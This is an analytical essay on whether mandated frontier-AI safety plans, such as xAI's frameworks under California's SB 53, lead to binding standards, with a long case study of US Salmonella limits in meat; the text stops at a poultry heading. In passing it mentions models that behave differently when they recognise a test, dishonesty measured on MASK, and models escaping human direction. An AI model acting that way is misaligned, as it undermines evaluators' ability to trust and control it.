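# Whether mandated AI safety plans lead to binding safety standards or take their place

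## What a mandated safety plan is and how it differs from a safety standard

A safety plan is a document in which a firm sets out how it will find, assess and reduce the risks of its own activity. In the United States, food processors and chemical plants have had to write such plans since the 1990s. Several governments now require them from frontier developers, the firms that train the most powerful AI models, and AI laws often call these plans "frontier AI frameworks". A substantive standard, by contrast, is a binding requirement, set or approved by government, on the result a firm must reach or the measure it must take. Most of the new AI laws require developers to plan but do not specify how safe a model must be. Some people who study regulation expect regulators to learn enough from planning duties to write standards later, while others expect the duties to take the place of standards.

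xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, shows what such a duty looks like in practice. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a law known as SB 53, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In the plan it wrote under that law, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test the company had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. For dishonesty the limit was 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares what a model answers to a neutral question with what it answers under pressure to lie. xAI had to keep to these figures once it had published them. But xAI had also picked them, and no official decides whether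 the right figure is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. In the replacement plan that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) still promised to apply criteria for acceptable risk, and gave no numbers for them.

### Three ways to regulate one hazard

The 1-in-20 figure concerns the risk that a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon. A legislature could address this risk in three ways. A prescriptive rule would name the measure, such as ordering every developer to run a certain kind of filter over user conversations and block a list of named topics. A performance standard would set the result and let developers choose how to reach it, such as ordering that no model answer more than 1 in 20 questions on an official test. Management-based regulation would require each developer to work out how its own model might help a weapon-maker, choose its own safeguards against that, write them down and act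 on them.

xAI's 2025 plan had a filter in it (one that watches for topics such as acquiring listed pathogens or growing them in animal cells) as well as a number. On paper it therefore looked like a prescriptive rule and a performance standard rolled together. In law it was neither, since xAI could rewrite both, and within six months the number was gone.

The three-way division comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), an article by Coglianese and Lazer, who were then at Harvard's Kennedy School. It sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Management-based regulation applies to the firm's planning, prescriptive rules (which the article calls technology-based) to its actions, and performance standards to the results. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 National Academies study of high-hazard industries, separates rules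 about means from rules about ends, and rules aimed at one cause of a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. Under this scheme, management-based regulation is a rule about means, aimed at the whole problem. Planning duties are therefore only partly flexible. They let firms choose their own valves and filters, but require managers to analyse hazards, keep records and revise their procedures. Some professionals call management-based rules "performance-based", so a claim that an industry has moved to performance-based regulation may mean only that its firms now write plans.

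### When each type fits

Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm usually knows better than government how to make its operations safe, but has too little reason to spend money on safety or reveal what it knows. The best type of rule therefore depends on what government can find out at reasonable cost. The two factors in their analysis are how cheaply a regulator can measure the results it cares about and how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

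| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Results hard to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Planning duty |

If firms are similar, a regulator can study the problem once and prescribe one fix for all of them. If it can measure results, it doesn't need to know how firms achieve them. Coglianese and Lazer find a strong theoretical case for mandatory planning only when the regulator can neither prescribe a common fix nor measure results. They qualify this with "all other things being equal", and they allow that requiring good management might sometimes work better than requiring the available technology, even when firms are alike. Still, their analysis presents mandatory planning mainly as a tool for regulators that lack better ones.

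The case for relying on planning duties alone therefore weakens as measurement improves. Coglianese and Lazer do not present this as a forecast, but it is hard to avoid if one accepts their table, because a problem moves up a row once a regulator can cheaply measure the result. They note that their analysis also applies to the separate parts of a larger problem, so a regulator might set a limit for the one hazard it can measure and leave the rest to firms' plans. A duty to plan hardens when it gains a substantive standard in this way.

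A performance standard can measure a proxy instead of the harm itself, as long as the proxy tracks the harm closely. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide emissions, which a regulator can calculate from a plant's inputs without measuring them at the chimney. AI developers already have plenty of tests that produce scores, but it is unclear whether those scores track real harm. xAI conceded in its 2025 plan that sound and realistic evaluations are difficult to construct, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The growing number of AI benchmarks therefore undermines the case for planning duties only if their scores predict real misuse.

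### Four things a law may demand

A law can make four separate demands about AI safety plans: that a company have a plan, that it follow the plan, that someone check, and that the plan be good enough. People often speak of companies being "held to" their safety plans without distinguishing between these demands.

A law that requires only a plan relies on the firm's self-interest to get the plan carried out. Coglianese and Lazer work out when this is reasonable. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net payoff from carrying out its plan. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, *E(M)*. Without a mandate, it will plan if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and it will carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would be positive, the government only needs to require planning. The firm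 will then find savings it had not thought worth searching for and act on them voluntarily.

Safety measures often cost firms more than they save, however, and then the law must also require firms to follow their plans. That requirement can discourage firms from planning, as Coglianese and Lazer show with an example. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of turning up a measure that saves the firm $1 million. Then *E(M)* is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning turns up a measure that benefits only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt, at a cost of $2 million. *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. The law therefore needs to require firms both to plan and to follow their plans, with penalties for failing to do either. Coglianese and Lazer think most situations call for this combination.

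Even under the combination, a company that must do what its plan promises has some incentive to promise less or to be vague. xAI dropped its figures in 2026, which is consistent with this incentive, though the company may have had other reasons.

Verification means that someone other than the firm checks whether it follows its plan. Government inspectors or private auditors can do this. Private auditors help a regulator with a small budget, but the firm chooses and pays them, which gives them a motive to be lenient, so the regulator has to watch the auditor as well as the firm. Governments also differ on when they review plans. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canadian regulators approved fish processors' safety plans before the processors could use them, while American regulators, who had less money, read the plans later, during inspections.

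None of this shows that a plan is good enough. An auditor with full access to xAI could have confirmed that a model gave dishonest answers on 49% of MASK questions, and the model would still have met xAI's threshold. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier xAI plan with the same two thresholds, calls them "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety. That verdict may be too harsh on the biology threshold, which at least concerns the hazard directly. But verification cannot settle whether either threshold is adequate, because it only checks whether the firm has met it. Judging the threshold itself requires a benchmark that the firm did not write.

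Only the last of the four demands is a substantive standard. It can be a number or a named measure in a regulation. It can also be official approval, if the official may refuse a plan because the remaining risk is too high. Approval is not a substantive standard if the official may refuse a plan only because a required heading is missing.

Coglianese and Lazer end their article by noting that the conditions that stop a government from setting standards also tend to stop it from recognising good management. A regulator that required plans because it could not measure results will have difficulty judging which plans are adequate.

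A general duty, such as a duty to take "reasonable care", falls somewhere between a plan and a specific rule. The National Academies' example is the American workplace safety statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Unlike a duty to plan, this lets a court or regulator judge employers by a standard they did not write themselves, so an employer who fully followed a poor plan could still be in breach. Unlike a specific rule, it does not tell the employer in advance what to do, and its content becomes clear mostly after something has gone wrong. The National Academies doubt that this is enough for catastrophic risks, because firms may underrate the chance of an accident and bankruptcy limits what they can pay. In *California SB 53* (2025), the idea appears only in a legislative finding that safety will depend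 partly on developers "taking due care", which expresses a hope but creates no enforceable duty.

### The case for planning duties in AI

Coglianese returned to the subject 22 years later with Crum, a computer scientist. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is clearly the kind of case that planning duties fit. The title contrasts a fixed barrier beside a road with a dog's leash, which allows some wandering but works only while a person holds it.

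Coglianese and Crum base much of their argument on the variety of AI. Some systems look for skin cancer and others recommend films, while large language models do thousands of jobs that their makers never listed. The systems also differ in the arrangement of their neural networks, their data and their training, and small changes in any of these can alter performance. The harms vary as well, and the examples Coglianese and Crum discuss include a fatal collision with a self-driving car, a teenager's suicide after social media algorithms had shown her material on self-harm, and hiring software that favoured men. They also cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of more than 1,000 AI risks. Regulation generalises over things that are reasonably similar and stable. They think AI is neither, so a single design rule or a uniform test will miss most of what matters.

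A fixed rule can also give false comfort. If a regulator bans the use of race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate through postal codes that correlate with race, and the ban may stop developers from detecting this.

Their other main reason is that AI systems change quickly. Developers reconfigure models and feed them new data, so a rule that suited last year's systems may not suit this year's. A regulation that copied the practice in xAI's December 2025 plan, for example, would have been out of date within half a year. To prevent cyberattacks, that plan relied on the company's basic policy of refusing criminal requests, because outside tests had put its models below the level of a human professional. The company's plan from the following June described frontier models in general as already able to give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among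 the company's defences.

Under the scheme Coglianese and Crum propose, a firm would document what its system is for and how it might fail, test it by attacking it (red-teaming), and keep revising its procedures as problems appear. Outsiders would review the plans. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing a road at night. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a reviewer of the company's plan would perhaps have asked for more testing in the dark, though nobody can know.

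They do not rule out standards altogether. A car's braking system should pass the ordinary braking test whether or not it contains AI. Where a risk is well specified, as when a user asks a chatbot how to harm himself, a regulation could require a set response, such as giving the details of a crisis hotline.

This exception may apply more widely than they suggest. Their argument from variety is about all uses of AI, whereas the laws on frontier developers cover a small group of firms and a short list of catastrophic hazards. A request for help with a listed pathogen is not obviously harder to specify than a request for help with self-harm, and xAI had already listed forbidden steps and set up a filter that answers requests for them with a brief refusal. For that hazard, the case for letting developers decide where to draw the line has to rest on the speed of change and the weakness of the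 tests. The case is much stronger for loss of control, where a model escapes human direction, because developers themselves cannot yet describe the scenarios precisely.

Coglianese and Crum also argue that planning duties fail without supervision. Firms can produce analyses that nobody uses, so audits are essential, and for riskier systems they would consider having a regulator approve the plan itself. In their view, some form of management-based duty "will always be needed" for AI, and any specific rules that regulators can write would add to it rather than replace it.

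## Why plans might lead to standards and why they might replace them

Coglianese and Crum expect regulators to add specific rules to planning duties wherever they can write them. On the learning view, planning duties also give regulators the ability to write these rules. On the substitution view, a government that has passed a planning law becomes less likely to write them, because firms, courts and officials come to treat the plans as enough.

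### How plans could turn into standards

Suppose six developers must each publish a plan for the risk that their models help someone make a biological weapon. An official learns from the plans which developers filter conversations and how they test the filters. She sees that four of the six retest their filters after every update. After a few years of asking developers why they do or don't retest, her staff can tell a good answer from a poor one. The developers have hired people to deal with her office and no longer treat its questions as an intrusion. When the agency requires every developer to retest after each update, four already comply, and they have a reason to support the rule because it binds their competitors.

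Some of this reasoning appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues recommend an approach they call "trust but verify", in which the state makes developers, who know the most about their models, publish what they know and have outsiders check it. They recommend this partly because seeing developers' safety practices helps a government judge whether it must intervene further. Much was still undisclosed in 2024. They cite an index of major developers' openness that year, on which the average score was 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what the developers did about them. They also hope that the explicit risk thresholds in companies' safety plans could lead to agreement on which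 risks to measure and how.

Bommasani and colleagues do not promise that standards will follow, and they take no position on any particular bill. They also warn that opportunities to make policy do not last indefinitely. This is a problem for the learning view, because a government may still be gathering evidence when its opportunity passes.

One historical example from Bommasani and colleagues shows a company's practice becoming a rule. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in all new cars in 1968, after years of argument and opposition from carmakers. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to settle its rules for AI. Carmakers had no duty to write safety plans in this case, and a seat belt is much easier to specify than a safe AI model.

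### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe how a government might move from broad requirements, which they call principles, to specific ones, which they call rules. A principle might require developers to reduce risks to "an acceptable level", while a rule might require them to test models for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. They recommend that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers meet them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Regulators would need powers to demand information and correct bad practice. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practice emerges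 and regulators gain skill, the approach "should likely become more rule-based".

This starting point is stricter than the duty to plan in California's SB 53, because it lets a regulator tell a developer that its plan leaves too much risk, even if the developer follows the plan perfectly. A government that only makes developers write and follow plans has therefore left out the part of the proposal in which officials practise judging whether a model is safe enough.

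Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice. Two concern the technology: the risks are changing quickly and nobody understands them well, and many safety practices are so new that it is unclear which ones work. Three concern developers. The first is that they are best placed to invent safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them full access to models. The second is that commercial incentives nevertheless push them to spend too little on safety. The third is that they can cope with vague law, because they are few and rich. The last two assumptions are that regulators lack expertise and information, and that they can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.

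If any of these is wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that a government might do better to start with more rules. They are also unsure whether commercial incentives make principles or rules the better choice, because a developer that wants to save money may interpret a principle in its own favor but may also look for gaps in a rule. The assumption that developers can cope with vague law looks weaker than it did in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues observe that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

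Whether plans lead to standards depends a lot on whether regulators can judge safety measures they don't know enough to prescribe. Coglianese and Lazer doubted that they can, and may be right about some judgments but not others. An official who has never built a filter can still notice that one developer tests its filter less thoroughly than another. To decide whether the best of six filters is good enough, she must know how much harm would still get through, and she would need much the same knowledge to write a performance standard. By comparing plans, she is therefore likely to learn the industry's best practice well before she learns what is safe. A rule based on that comparison will tend to bring weaker developers up to the level of the best without making the best improve.

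Regulators can also write rules first and learn from them afterward. Schuett and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulation largely began with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts, which were later modified by a more principle-based approach. A regulator that writes a rule too early may discover its flaws by trying to enforce it.

### How plans could take the place of standards

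Much of the evidence for the substitution view comes from American employment law. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) examines laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct, staff training and a complaints procedure. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of an effective programme, and a judge can hardly tell afterwards whether it worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt a programme and keep breaking the law.

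Harassment cases show how this happens. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could avoid liability for some harassment by supervisors if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Krawiec found that many lower courts treated having a policy as enough, though the Supreme Court never said it was. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency that had a policy, a complaints procedure the employee had not used and a two-hour training session. In a 2000 case, an employee of a supermarket chain had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company could not be considered to know of the harassment because the complaints had not gone through the channels named in its policy.

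Krawiec also looked for evidence that compliance programmes change behaviour and found little. More than 90% of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code, yet many studies found no significant link between such codes and what employees did. She concedes that many of these studies had weak methods, as did the ones that found an effect.

In AI, the equivalent would be a court or agency that accepted a published safety plan as proof that a developer had been careful. The parallel is imperfect because Krawiec wrote about laws that reward companies for having a programme, while the new AI laws order developers to have one. The judges in her cases were also generalists who dealt with employers of every kind. A specialist agency that oversees a handful of developers could examine their plans much more closely, if it had the staff and the power.

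Specific rules can produce empty compliance too. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker 2018), a review for the British government, cites the presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons". The review also cites studies that blame the collapse of Enron and WorldCom partly on accountants who exploited the detailed wording of accounting rules. The risk of empty compliance is therefore a poor reason to prefer prescriptive rules to plans, but a better reason to prefer performance standards, provided that someone can measure the result.

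#### Who decides what the words mean

Krawiec argues that companies and their advisers are usually the first to interpret vague laws. She draws on research by Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, and her colleagues. In 1992, they reported that journals for personnel managers and practising lawyers had greatly exaggerated the danger of lawsuits for wrongful dismissal. Edelman's group estimated that these lawsuits cost employers very little, and a study by the research institute RAND put the annual cost of jury trials at $2.56 per worker. The journals recommended formal evaluation procedures and protective clauses in staff manuals, which was the kind of work their readers were paid to do. In 1999, Edelman and colleagues used the term "endogeneity" to describe how organisations help to create the meaning of the laws that govern them. Professional associations, seminars and newsletters spread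 one reading of a law until it seems obvious, and courts may then adopt it.

The same could happen to "acceptable risk", a term that xAI's 2026 plan did not define with numbers. If every developer's lawyers and auditors settle on similar wording, an official who wants a stricter meaning will have to argue against the practice of the whole industry.

But someone who holds the learning view would welcome similar wording, because a regulator can turn a shared vocabulary into a rule. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how this happened with a cybersecurity framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's categories. In 2017, a presidential order and a budget office memo gave agencies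 90 days to report how they were applying it, and agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets.

Liu contrasts this with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that the Obama administration announced in 2012 and meant to turn into law. Industry attacked the 2015 draft as a barrier to innovation, advocacy groups criticized its loopholes, and no one in Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes this failure to the fact that the executive branch controlled federal agencies' budgets but had no similar power over Facebook or Google. In Liu's view, the change from guidance to law "doesn't happen naturally".

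These were voluntary schemes, so they are only indirect evidence about mandatory plans. The cybersecurity framework also remains voluntary for private infrastructure companies. Liu says several states "hardened" it further by giving companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes follow recognised standards such as this one. But this defence does not oblige companies to achieve any particular result, so it is not a substantive standard and is closer to the liability discounts that Krawiec criticises.

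#### What a weak law does to the chance of a strong one

A planning law may also use up the political will for anything stricter. Legislators can say they have dealt with the problem, and companies can ask them to let the law work before adding to it. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco to argue for openness about risks, but it is also an example of a mild disclosure duty that stood in the way of stronger rules. After research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the federal government in 1966 required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking may be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and weaker federal regulation then overrode tougher efforts by the states.

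Governments may have their own reasons to prefer vague duties. Decker reports an argument that policymakers favour broad goals in areas such as finance partly because companies then take the blame when something goes wrong. Officials who set a limit on dangerous answers share responsibility for that limit, which they can avoid, or at least make less visible, by asking for a plan instead.

Whether a planning law displaces a standard depends on what the legislature would otherwise have passed. If it would realistically have passed nothing, the planning law replaces no standard. The privacy bill failed even though Congress had no weaker privacy law to satisfy it, which suggests that pressure for a standard can fade without a planning law. Publishing plans can also create new pressure, because journalists and legislators can point to the specific promises a developer has broken.

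Bommasani and colleagues respond similarly to the charge of "transparency washing", the pursuit of disclosure without any real change. They argue that public information lets journalists, researchers and campaigners hold companies to account, and that a government should have a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. Their reply is much weaker if a government publishes companies' safety plans but has no procedure for analysing and acting on them.

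Finally, an agency set up to read plans may never learn to set limits. It may hire people who can check that a document covers every required topic, but setting a limit takes people who can measure a hazard, choose a figure and defend it against a lawsuit. Schuett and colleagues would reply that an agency has to start somewhere, and that staff who assess safety cases learn much of what they would need to know to write rules. That seems right if the agency can reject a safety case, but doubtful if it can only ask whether the document exists.

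### An illustration of the cost of waiting

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the argument for waiting. Suppose a correct safety standard is worth 1 unit a year and the government cares about the next ten years. If the government writes a standard now, the standard has a 40% chance of being correct, so acting now is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If it first spends two years studying developers' plans, the chance rises to 80%, but only eight years remain. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, provided the government still writes a standard.

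Let *p* be the probability that it does. Waiting is worth 6.4*p*, which is more than 4 only if *p* is above 62.5%. If the study takes four years instead of two, waiting is worth 4.8*p*, and *p* must be above about 83%. Even if every other number here is right, the learning view's case for waiting fails if *p* is too low.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats a wrong standard as worthless, but one may do damage. If that damage is 0.25 a year, acting now is worth only 2.5, while waiting is worth 6*p*, so waiting is better once *p* is above about 42%. The model also leaves out accidents that the plans prevent in the meantime, and counting them would also favour waiting.

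Being able to correct mistakes favours acting now. Suppose a government with a wrong standard could replace it after two years, with the same 80% chance of success. Acting now would then be worth up to 4 + (0.6 × 0.8 × 8) = 7.84, which is more than waiting could yield. In practice, a government might never correct the standard. But if it is as likely to correct a bad standard as to write a first one, acting now is still better for any value of *p*. The case for waiting therefore depends on bad standards being harmful or hard to remove.

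The model also weights every year equally, although a catastrophe in the first two years could outweigh everything after it. It treats *p* as fixed too, but a planning law would raise *p* if the learning view is right and lower it if the substitution view is right.

### Four questions for judging a case

Other industries have had planning requirements for decades, so we can look at what happened to those requirements. Four questions help distinguish learning, where plans lead to standards, from substitution, where plans replace them.

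1. Who decides whether a plan is good enough? If only the company does, officials get no practice in judging safety, and a company can satisfy the law with a poor plan.
2. What comparable information reaches the regulator? An official cannot rank six plans if each developer uses its own tests. Results from a common test, or injury counts on a common form, make it possible to compare companies and to see whether their plans work.
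3. Can the regulator set standards without new legislation? An agency that already has this power can act on what it learns. One that lacks it must persuade a legislature, as the Obama administration failed to do on privacy.
4. What preceded each change, and did the change last? A limit that follows ten years of inspections is better evidence of learning than one that follows a fatal explosion. A limit that the next government repeals is weak evidence that planning duties lead to lasting standards.

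### Disasters and the choice of cases

Even good answers to these questions leave the causes uncertain. After a disaster, the public demands action and legislators tend to change whatever law was in force. If companies had been working under planning duties, the accident makes plans look inadequate and specific rules look necessary. If they had been working under specific rules, the accident can make those rules look inadequate and planning look necessary. The Three Mile Island inquiry, for example, criticised training that put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. A standard that appears after an accident might therefore owe nothing to earlier plans, or it might take all its content from them, if officials had already learned what to require and were waiting for the chance.

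The choice of cases can mislead too. Writers on regulation tend to study laws that led to something notable, and a planning duty that stayed unchanged for thirty years attracts less attention. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately chose moments when regulation could have altered the outcome, and some commenters on their draft thought it described too few policy failures. Liu compares one success with one failure, but the two differed in whom they covered, how the government could apply pressure and how politically divisive the subject was, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Systematic evidence is also scarce. Decker, whose research goes up to 2015, found little empirical work on how goals-based and rules-based approaches perform in practice.

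Governments require plans selectively. If they follow the reasoning of Coglianese and Lazer, they do so where results are hard to measure and companies differ. Standards are difficult to write for such industries whether or not the law requires plans. If an industry still has no standards after twenty years, that does not prove that plans took their place, because the hazard may have stayed hard to measure.

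Tracing where a standard's content came from reveals more. If its numbers or required measures first appeared in companies' plans, or in what inspectors found when they checked those plans, the planning duty contributed to the standard even if an accident got it passed.

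## Food safety plans and Salmonella limits in the United States

A 1996 regulation required American meat and poultry plants to write safety plans and limited how often a plant's raw meat could test positive for Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. Plants must still write the plans, but a court took away most of the limits' legal force in 2001, and attempts to replace the limits have mostly stalled.

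### A plan for ground beef

The plans follow a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). At a plant that buys beef trimmings and sells them as raw ground beef, for example, managers first draw a flow chart of the process and list what could go wrong at each stage. The trimmings may arrive with bacteria on them, the bacteria may multiply if the meat gets warm, and a worn grinder may shed bits of metal.

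The managers then choose the critical control points, which are the stages where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and set a limit for each one. *Raw, Ground Model* (2012), a template for such a plan, uses limits on time and temperature. The owner or a deputy notes the room temperature, then measures the meat with a calibrated thermometer within the time allowed at that temperature. The plan must also cover what staff will do when a reading is over the limit, how managers will check that the system works, and what records they will keep. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies choose the limits themselves and need no official approval before they start.

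Keeping meat cold slows bacteria but does not kill them. A slaughterhouse can wash carcasses with hot water or acid, but a grinding plant cannot use those treatments because they work on the surface of a whole carcass. The amount of Salmonella in ground beef therefore depends heavily on the trimmings the plant buys. A plant could keep perfect temperature records and still sell badly contaminated beef.

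### The 1996 rule

Federal inspectors used to rely mainly on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made 732 people ill and killed four children, according to The National Law Review. The cause was E. coli O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium.

Three years later, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat for the US Department of Agriculture, issued *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996). The rule required every plant to write a HACCP plan and follow it. Slaughterhouses also had to test carcasses for ordinary E. coli, a sign of faecal contamination. FSIS itself would test raw products for Salmonella, and plants had to stay within a limit.

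FSIS said it could not rely on plans alone because "these regulations are not self-enforcing" and because, given its duty to inspect meat, it could not assume that a plant's system worked. It expected the Salmonella tests to cost the agency about $2 million a year nationwide. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the result had become cheap to measure, so the case for relying only on plans was weak.

FSIS set the limit for each product at the share of samples that tested positive in its national surveys: 1% for steers and heifers, 7.5% for ground beef, 20% for broilers (young chickens raised for meat) and 49.9% for ground turkey. A plant could therefore comply even if nearly half its ground turkey carried Salmonella. FSIS acknowledged that the limits did not represent a safe level, because there was no scientific basis for calculating one. The limits forced plants with above-average contamination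 to catch up with the average, and FSIS intended to lower the limits as the average improved.

None of these numbers came from companies' plans. Large plants first needed a plan in January 1998, on the day the limits began to apply to them. FSIS had considered using industry surveys to set the limits, but nobody submitted any. FSIS intended to take about 250 samples from each major slaughterhouse in the year before the limits applied and give the plant the results, partly to help it design its plan. Because the standard did not develop from an earlier duty to plan, the 1996 rule is weak evidence for the learning view.

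### What 53 samples can show

For ground beef, FSIS tested a set of 53 samples and allowed at most 5 positives. If a share *p* of a plant's beef carries Salmonella and the samples are independent, the number of positives follows a binomial distribution, and the plant's chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ (from k = 0 to 5) C(53, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(53 − k)

where C(53, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 53.

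| Share of beef with Salmonella | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three sets in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 99% | Almost zero |
| 7.5% (the limit) | 80% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 3% | 91% |

The middle row agrees with the rule, in which FSIS aimed for a plant at the limit to pass about 80% of the time and put the chance of three straight failures at under 1%. After one failure, the plant had to take action to meet the limit. After two, it had to reassess its HACCP plan. After three, FSIS would suspend inspection, and a plant cannot legally sell meat that FSIS has not inspected.

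If two grinders have identical plans and complete temperature records, but the trimmings they buy leave 7.5% of one's beef contaminated and 20% of the other's, an inspector who reads the records will see no difference. The Salmonella test will usually show the difference in one set of samples, and almost certainly over three. The test also gives the average grinder a reason to improve, since a plant exactly at the limit fails one set in five while a plant at half the limit hardly ever fails. Contamination may cluster in particular batches, so real results would be somewhat less predictable than the table implies.

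### Supreme Beef

The first serious challenge to the limits came from Supreme Beef Processors, a beef-grinding company in Texas that had introduced its HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing in November and found Salmonella in 47% of the samples, then in 20.8% in a second round the following spring. The company objected that its own tests on parallel samples had found Salmonella in only 7.5%. If that had been the plant's true rate, FSIS would have got a result like its second one in only about one set of samples in 600.

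FSIS agreed to delay the third round after Supreme Beef committed to installing a supply of very hot water on its trimming lines, then cancelled the delay when it learned that the company was only considering it. By October 1999, the company was failing again. It promised to meet the limit within 180 days but did not explain how. On the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors, Supreme Beef sued, and a district judge blocked the withdrawal.

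The company was bankrupt by the time the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled in its favour. The statute allows the department to reject meat prepared under "insanitary conditions" that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. Higginbotham (2001), in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, read "rendered" to mean that something harmful must happen to the meat inside the plant. Supreme Beef said its Salmonella had arrived in the trimmings, and the department did not dispute this. By limiting Salmonella in the finished beef, FSIS was therefore also regulating the meat the company bought, which the statute did not allow.

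The department argued that Salmonella was a proxy for poor hygiene. But FSIS tested only the finished beef, so it could not tell how much contamination the plant had added. Showing that the grinder spread Salmonella from one piece of meat to another would not have been enough either. Normal cooking kills Salmonella, so the law did not treat its presence in raw beef as making the beef injurious.

The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests* (2001) reported that the limits failed in court because Salmonella was not an "adulterant", the legal term for something that makes food unlawful to sell. The court's stated reason was narrower, although a footnote in its opinion said the USDA had no power to regulate levels of bacteria that are not adulterants.

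This ruling made it very hard to regulate grinders by results. Buying cleaner trimmings is one of the few things a grinder can do about Salmonella, and FSIS had suggested in 1996 that grinders write requirements into their contracts with suppliers. The court cited that suggestion against the agency. Before the rule was final, someone had also warned FSIS that its legal theory was flawed, and the agency had replied that it had "ample statutory authority". Of the four questions for judging a case, the one about legal power mattered most here, because FSIS knew what it wanted to require and had the test results to enforce it but lacked the authority.

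FSIS kept testing after the ruling. Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella* reports that the department said two failed sets would lead to an in-depth review of a grinder's safety systems. The department also maintained that it could still close plants that broke other legal requirements. By 2013, according to The National Provisioner's *Changes to Salmonella testing for raw beef*, FSIS's usual response to a failed set was a food safety assessment. Exceeding the limit had become a reason to examine a company's plan more closely, but the limit was no longer a substantive standard because exceeding it did not in itself break the law.

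In 2019, FSIS proposed a stricter test for ground beef that allowed 2 positives in 48 samples. A plant at the old 7.5% limit would pass only about 29% of the time. FSIS cited continued outbreaks linked to ground beef, and it acknowledged that the 2001 ruling had limited its ability to enforce such standards directly.

### The bacteria that FSIS banned

FSIS had much more success with E. coli O157:H7. In 1994, the year after the Jack in the Box outbreak became national news, it declared the strain an adulterant in raw ground beef. If a batch tests positive, the company can't sell it as raw beef, no matter how the bacteria got there or how good the company's plan is. Industry groups sued and lost. The court did not accept that ordinary cooking made the meat safe, because many Americans eat hamburgers rare. In 2011, FSIS extended the ban to six related strains that also cause severe illness.

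The ban on E. coli O157:H7 is a true performance standard and has lasted for more than thirty years. But an outbreak prompted it, before plants had to write HACCP plans. Regulators later banned other strains because of evidence about which ones made people ill. Neither decision relied on companies' plans.

The ban also avoided the problem that defeated the Salmonella limits. FSIS had used those limits to measure how well plants controlled contamination over time, and it let individual batches with Salmonella go on sale. With O157:H7, it only had to show that the meat itself was dangerous. To do the same for Salmonella, FSIS would have to overcome the long-standing argument that people make the meat safe by cooking it.

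### Attempts to ban Salmonella in poultry

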